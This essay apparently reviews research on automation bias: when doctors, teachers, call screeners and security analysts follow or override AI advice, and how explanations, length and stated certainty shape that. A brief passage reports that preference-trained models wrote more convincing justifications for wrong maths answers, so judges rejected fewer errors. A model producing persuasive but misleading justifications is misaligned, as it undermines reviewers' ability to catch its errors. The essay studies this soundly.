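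The label also made little difference compared with how far everyone was from the deserved mark. Although the answer was practically on the screen, teachers closed only about half of the gap in the harsh version, whoever had suggested the mark. Some may have disagreed that the work deserved an 8, and no group marked it without a suggestion, so the experiment can't establish how much of the remaining error came from the suggested 5. Still, a colleague's suggestion seems to have most of the effect that an AI's does.

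Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as more competent. But teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the algorithm's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also made these ratings after giving their mark, so they may have been justifying it.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The main contrary evidence comes from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each referral from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or referred again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the referral without an investigation.

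The county later discovered a fault that had fed the model wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of a family's actual records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers used the tool. They investigated 71% of the referrals that met the supervisor threshold, up from 58% of those that would have met it before the tool was introduced. But they didn't rely on the score alone. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have picked the right ones, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals whose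 score was too low, and for 15% of the other investigated referrals.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool flagged for supervisor approval and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference is only nine points, and 57% is still well above their overall investigation rate of 45%. These overrides were harder because they needed approval. Many of the errors were also small, so some of the families flagged by mistake were probably just under the threshold and worth a visit anyway.

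De-Arteaga and colleagues credit workers' access to the call and the county's records, which held the correct information, and their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed neither its reasons nor its inputs. The researchers suggest that showing them might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

Workers can override a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. The county intended the score mainly for calls that were vague or inconclusive. A worker who decides the clear cases from the call alone and consults the score for the rest will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without suspecting a fault. This may be why the workers could correct so many scores while the fault persisted. If so, the result is weaker evidence that workers can detect errors, though the corrections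 were just as useful to the children concerned.

### Good advice that people give too little weight

People can also lose accuracy by discounting an AI that is right. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI agreed with a panel of five senior specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy.

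The radiologists hadn't ignored the AI, since its predictions brought their own estimates about 18% closer to it. The researchers fitted a model of how they combined the two sources, using the logarithm of the odds:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds from own reading + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

Someone who updated correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. In an invented example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability would rise to 71% with weights of 1, but only to 35% with the fitted weights.

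But 71% would usually be too high as well, because the radiologist and the AI have both used the same X-ray and their findings overlap. A careful radiologist would count only the new information in the AI's prediction. In the model that best matched the data, radiologists instead treated the prediction as independent evidence.

This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, the radiologist puts the chance at 60% after seeing a shadow on the image, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, the AI's estimate looks like further evidence of disease, and the fitted model raises the radiologist's estimate to about 67%. But if the AI's estimate already reflects the same shadow, it is more likely a reason to go below 60%.

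The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent. It did harm when its prediction was intermediate, and also when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore address only one of their errors. They also needed to know when its prediction could improve on their own judgment, as with the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues measured.

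People can give an AI's advice too little weight and still become complacent. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" for the rejection of good automated advice. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgment. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms under some conditions, and Castelo and colleagues found more aversion on tasks people regard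 as subjective. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger among experts.

The term "algorithm aversion" implies a dislike of algorithms, which most measures of underreliance can't detect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. It put the rate of algorithm aversion at about 45% in each group, but counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion. The harder rounds also hid one feature completely, so participants couldn't check the advice by looking. Participants who trusted their own eyes slightly too much would therefore get the same score as those who disliked algorithms.

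The figure is similar among physicians. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy in medical decision making* (2024) counts 359 diagnoses in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physicians stayed wrong in 170 of them (47%), and in 160 when the AI also gave an explanation.

### Whether experience protects people

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted more of the wrong suggestions, but they may just have been better at reading mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) adds the missing comparison by having nine readers assess the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI.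 The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents who read written breast-imaging reports. Early-stage residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The early-stage residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was correct and 3 when it was wrong, so they had some doubts but often followed it anyway.

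However, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how much AI assistance helped or hurt 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. The results are compatible if experienced readers lose less from wrong advice and also gain less from right advice. The two effects would offset each other in an average over all cases, but a study that looks only at the AI's errors would show only the smaller loss.

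The kind of experience also matters. All the advanced residents in Atman's study had completed a breast-imaging rotation. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had worked for more than ten years on average, but never with the invented disease, and they made the same mistakes as the general public. In the Greek experiment, the extra deference to a harsh algorithm appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Experience seems to help when it lets someone judge the case without the AI, and general seniority and confidence with technology are poor substitutes for that kind of experience.

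### What could explain the different results

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers describe similar behaviour. The call screeners, often cited as people who catch an algorithm's errors, went along with 57% of its mistaken flags. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, often cited as proof that even experts are prone to automation bias, chose the wrong category 54.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because investigating a family just below the threshold may be the right decision. But De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers followed wrong scores less than right ones, whereas Dratsch and colleagues reported how often radiologists were wrong. The second measure makes the same degree of resistance look much worse.

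Error rates do not appear to explain the rest, since people relied more on the less accurate systems. Half of the recommendations that Qazi's treatment group could consult were wrong, and the labels in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had no value for any patient, yet people followed both. The call screeners overrode a tool whose scores were usually close to correct. A high error rate can reduce reliance only when people can tell that the system is making errors.

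Physicians in the Vinas experiments got feedback after every patient, but it did little to help them recognize bad AI advice, because their own choices determined what the feedback showed. Call screeners have a similar problem, since nobody visits the families whose referrals they close, but they still did better than the physicians.

Independent information is a stronger candidate. The screeners had heard a caller describe the situation and could open records that the fault hadn't affected, whereas a radiologist given a mammogram and a suggested category can check the suggestion only against the mammogram. But access to information isn't enough. The Greek teachers had a list of which answers were correct and still left much of the error uncorrected. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing the idea by giving radiologists clinical histories that the AI didn't have. The histories improved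 accuracy by about 4% but didn't help the radiologists make better use of the AI.

The screeners may also have benefited from normally hearing the allegation before they saw the tool's score, since the tool can't score a referral until one is made. By contrast, the physicians in the Vinas experiments saw the label before deciding on each patient, and the Greek teachers saw the wrong mark before giving their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department of its own research, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

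The most plausible explanation is that people resist wrong AI advice when they have their own source of information, know how to interpret it, and have started using it before the advice arrives. An analyst in a security operations center may have the information and know how to interpret it, but not have started using it if the alert opens with the AI's verdict. The evidence for each condition is indirect, because no experiment has varied all of them separately.

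## When explanations help people catch AI errors

An analyst who sees the AI's verdict before looking at the logs can no longer judge the alert independently. An explanation might partly make up for this, because the analyst can reject a verdict whose reasons don't make sense. This hope motivates much of research on explainable AI.

Explanations might also reduce underreliance. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a trial in which software monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Dispatchers tended to disregard the alerts, possibly because the software did not explain them or because it raised many false alarms, but nobody has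 studied which of these led to the disregard.

### Explanations that increased agreement

Early experiments seemed to confirm that explanations help people catch AI errors. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in every comparable study it reviewed.

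They therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. The third used the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short human-written argument for the law-school questions.

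On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI's highlights were added. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations didn't add to the improvement. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

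The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants also learned the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore noticed these mistakes and began to discount the AI.

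### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking it often isn't worth the effort. In their account, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. People tend to weigh the time and effort each option takes against how likely it is to give the right answer and how much the right answer is worth, though they may not do so consciously. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much less work than doing the task alone.

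They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Hypothetical times illustrate why the size of the maze should matter. A person who checks the suggested path has to trace it every time and also solve the maze in the one case in five where the path is wrong.

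| | Time to solve the maze alone | Time to trace the path | Average time when checking the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 + (0.2 × 10) = 10 seconds |
| Hard maze | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 + (0.2 × 100) = 30 seconds |

The path saves no time in the easy maze, so it shouldn't change how often people check. In the hard maze, it cuts the time needed to get a reliable answer by 70%.

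The first experiment, with 340 participants, mostly fitted this prediction. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too. In the second experiment, the AI gave some participants the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to map onto the maze one step at a time. These participants overrelied on the AI more than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, so the extra effort of using it probably made the difference.

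A fourth experiment, with 114 participants, varied the reward. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong, catching every error earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal the pay for 30 seconds and about half a second of work. Money can't have been the only motive, because participants in the first three experiments received no bonus for accuracy and still rejected many wrong suggestions.

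In the fifth experiment, people could work with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits or with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one, so they seem to have known which explanation saved them effort.

In the third experiment, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw these paths followed a wrong suggestion. Each participant probably saw three wrong suggestions, and zero errors in 45 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The larger problem is that the software must detect the mistake to colour the path this way, and a real system that could do so would usually correct its answer instead of displaying it.

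The ordinary highlighted paths are better evidence, but they accurately showed how the AI had reached its answer, and a path through a wall is plainly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are less reliable, and that their participants were crowd workers solving puzzles that some of them enjoyed.

SOC analysts have less reason to check than people solving these mazes. In the earlier laptop example, about 0.6% of alerts with a "benign" verdict were malicious, while 20% of the maze suggestions were wrong, so each check is about 33 times less likely to find an error. A missed intrusion costs far more than a missed bonus, but the organisation bears most of that cost, while the analyst has to spend the time checking. If an explanation cuts each check from five minutes to 20 seconds, checking sixty alerts takes 20 minutes instead of five hours.

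The account depends on the benefits and drawbacks people perceive. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. An analyst who has never seen the AI make a mistake may not check it even when checking takes seconds.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to verify

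Fok and Weld, who had both worked on Bansal's experiments, go further and argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is hard to find but quick to check. Examples include a path through a maze and a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives the birthplace someone asked about. A list of words that influenced a classifier usually doesn't help people verify its answer, because the list describes how the classifier reached the answer but not whether it is right.

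People can benefit even from a poor AI if its explanations let them verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 80% of the time and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. If the person accepts those answers and solves the rest alone, their expected accuracy is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80), or 82%.

Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation helped just as much. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public. It would be a fairer test to have someone classify them without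 knowing the results.

Some explanations can expose a wrong answer but can't confirm a right one, and others do the reverse. Suppose an AI answers a question about a maze and shows a path to an exit as its explanation. If the path goes through a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but its answer may still be right because another path to the same exit might exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, even a valid path to one exit does little to confirm the answer, because the person also needs the shortest paths to the other two.

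A "benign" verdict on the laptop is hard to verify, like the answer to the question about the closest exit. The analyst can confirm that the laptop was due for an update and still not know whether an intruder was also using it. A "malicious" verdict is often easier to verify, because a single log entry that shows a stolen password in use may be enough. Explanations are therefore likely to help less with "benign" verdicts, which lead analysts to close alerts.

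Checking every sentence of an explanation also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and AI models detected omissions, contradictions and invented details in chains of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest to detect. An explanation of the laptop alert could contain only true statements and still omit the email attachment that started the command.

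Adding information to an explanation seems to help people catch errors more than improving its prose. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether an AI's answers to maths problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's justification, a difference that could be due to chance. In larger tests with AI models as judges, the most accurate models tended to give some of the least useful justifications for telling right answers from wrong ones.

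Training a model to produce responses that people prefer could also make its errors harder to catch. For one small model, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that AI judges had accepted before seeing any justification. The judges rejected 71.7% of these after reading justifications from an early version of the model, but only 60.2% when the justifications came from the model after a round of preference training. Comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem, or checking factual claims against an outside source, helped the judges, but rephrasing the justifications did not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people relied less on wrong answers, and more appropriately on right ones, when the answers came with sources.

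### Readers who can't verify the answer

Fok and Weld's claim implies that explanations should do little for people who cannot check them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using high-school graduates and difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. Each condition had 25 participants.

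| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

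(The paper reports overall accuracy, from which the rates for wrong answers follow.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this. Compared with participants who saw only the answer, those who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as participants who saw arguments on both sides. The main difference was that people who saw both sides accepted fewer answers of either kind, which would be an advantage in a security operations center, where a missed intrusion is usually the more harmful mistake.

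Each percentage comes from only about 100 decisions, so the differences between rates for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. If the benefit of full reasoning is real, people can learn something from an explanation even when they can't verify the answer, perhaps by noticing hesitation or contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that people use inconsistencies to judge whether an answer is unreliable.

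### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations on specialists who could compare them with a scan. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, which gave 2,020 assessments in total. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

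- 24 radiologists had no AI.
- 24 saw a plain answer, which was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

All the advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers left its mistakes in. The table shows the results for the three groups with AI. "Followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the AI, or the first one if the AI gave a list.

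| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed when only the explanation was right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
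| Followed when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The gain from step-by-step reasoning has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. The other two gains are small enough to be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and override the AI's mistakes.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed far fewer of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses than those who saw a ranked list, but about as many as those who saw a plain answer. The reasoning didn't visibly help them catch errors compared with a plain answer, and the ranked list may have made errors harder to catch. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in four of those the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list.

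The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on the AI's reasoning. If they had been checking it, mistakes should have made them more suspicious of the diagnosis. But the step-by-step group followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. The other two groups followed correct diagnoses somewhat less often when the explanation was wrong, but whether the diagnosis was correct usually mattered much more. The radiologists may have compared the suggested diagnosis with the scan and paid little attention to the explanation.

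Some of the 12.2 points probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got one more case right than with plain answers, and three more than with the first diagnosis on the ranked list. Suppose radiologists are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Each case makes up 5% of the total, so each additional correct diagnosis from the AI would raise their accuracy by 3 points:

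(0.90 − 0.30) × 5 points = 3 points

Under this assumption, better advice would account for 3 points of the 7.2-point gap between the step-by-step and plain-answer groups, and 9 points of the 9.7-point gap between the step-by-step and ranked-list groups.

The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. Second, they compared the groups on only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with plain answers, 95.8% with ranked lists and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning.

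The matched comparison weakens their conclusion less than it first appears to. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and radiologists who followed most of the wrong diagnoses on ranked lists could hardly have reached 95.8% accuracy unless the AI was right on nearly all of them. The comparison therefore suggests that format matters little when the advice is right, but it can't show whether reasoning helps people reject wrong advice.

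The full experiment contains little evidence on that question either. GPT-4 was wrong on five cases with plain answers, seven with ranked lists and four with step-by-step reasoning, and these weren't all the same cases. The 30.4% in the step-by-step group represents 28 of 92 decisions about four patients, so a single obvious AI mistake could have changed it considerably.

GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher by accepting every diagnosis it gave. GPT-4 is also an old model by late 2026, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but the results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

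### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what happens when an AI has a systematic fault that its explanation should reveal. In their 2023 experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. All saw advice from an AI, and about half also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that influenced the AI.

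For some patients, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

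Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Advice from the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Advice from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, though the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of it. But they were associated with similar small gains with both models, and one would expect a larger gain with the biased model if they had exposed its bias.

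Heatmaps make verification difficult even when they accurately show what influenced the AI. The clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, work out that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the AI is using age as a shortcut. Even then, the clinician has to make the diagnosis from scratch, because many people over 80 do have pneumonia and the AI may be, as Fok and Weld put it, right for the wrong reason. Image explanations have also added little in a less adversarial test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI advice and to 88.5% when highlighted images were added, a further gain so small that it could be due to chance.

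Spitzer's positive result and Jabbour's negative one are compatible because they measure different things. Spitzer's 12.2-point gain is an average over advice that was right 80% of the time. An explanation can raise that average by leading people to accept more good advice, without helping them reject bad advice. A biased model gives much less good advice, so this benefit largely disappears.

Step-by-step reasoning could also expose mistakes better than heatmaps, but only if it mentions specific findings that the reader can compare with the scan, and a mistake in one of those findings undermines the diagnosis. The reader also needs the skill and time to make the comparison. Spitzer's study met many of these conditions, yet its radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as without it.

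The highlighted paths in the hard mazes are the clearest case of an explanation that reduced overreliance. For the laptop alert, the closest equivalent would be to display, beside the verdict, the process log entry that shows what started the command. Ordinary software would have to copy the entry from the log, since a language model might invent it.

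## How the wording of an explanation changes what people believe

An AI could explain its "benign" verdict on the laptop in ten words or a hundred, and could begin with "I'm not sure, but" or "I am certain". In experiments, such differences in wording usually change what people believe, even when every version gives the same facts and the system chooses its wording without regard to whether the verdict is right. In that case, the wording shouldn't change how likely the analyst thinks an intrusion is.

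### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

People judge whether information is true partly by its processing fluency, the ease with which they take it in. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had no connection with whether a statement was true.

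Treating fluency, or ease of reading, as a sign of truth is often reasonable, because people have usually met true statements more often than false ones, and familiar statements are easier to read. It works badly with language models, whose errors are as easy to read as their correct statements.

People also tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of understanding. In experiments from 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. When participants rated themselves again after writing out step by step how some of the devices worked, their ratings fell. They hadn't read an explanation first, so the comparison with AI explanations is only an analogy. But an analyst who has read three clear sentences about deployment tools may well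 feel that the alert makes sense, and notice the gap in their understanding only when a colleague asks what started the command.

People's confidence after reading AI output is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants' average confidence in their wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants who read retrieved passages were even more confident than those who read explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

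### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an AI's answer from its explanation. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and PaLM2.

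The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which participants never saw. This internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve, the measure used earlier for the sepsis model, of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Most of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful therefore didn't reach participants.

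Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers selected questions across levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and someone who knew roughly how well these models usually perform would have guessed too high. The selection doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

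In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. People thought an answer more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version with no reasons, a difference that is probably due to chance.

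The longer explanations also contained more detail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of length. A 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo comes closer. They gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam wouldn't affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to sit the exam were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but less persuaded by nine weak ones. An analyst with sixty alerts to clear has a stake in the answer but little time to think about it, so it isn't clear which group is the better comparison.

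Steyvers and colleagues cite Petty and Cacioppo as support, along with a 2006 paper by Daniel Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's paper is an odd choice, because it found that needlessly long words made a writer seem less intelligent. Length can make an explanation more credible, but being hard to read can make it less so. Language models tend to write long text that is easy to read.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why the explanations sound more certain than the models' internal confidence justifies. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. The other is that once a model has selected an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer. If the second guess is right, an explanation that follows an answer will tend to support it, even when the answer was doubtful.

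These participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. An analyst who can read a process log has a better chance of noticing a bad explanation, though participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

### "I'm not sure" and "I am certain"

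Stated certainty has a larger effect than length. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "I'm pretty sure" (52%) and "I'm fairly sure" (68%) probably means nothing, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance. Participants had little to go on except the phrase, however, whereas an analyst also has the logs.

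Wording that expresses doubt can improve decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate.

Uncertain wording helps only if the system uses it more often when it is wrong. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people thought an answer was more likely to be right as the explanations went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and overestimated the models less. Their own answers to the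 questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one. In triage, knowing that a "benign" verdict is doubtful could be enough, since an analyst can escalate the alert without solving it.

Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. One question involved a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers prompted it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for two carts stuck together. In a SOC, an instruction to "express appropriate uncertainty" could lead a model to produce unfounded reasons for doubt that an analyst then wastes time checking. This change in content also means the experiment didn't hold the facts perfectly constant.

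### Links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Liao and others later had 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
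|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

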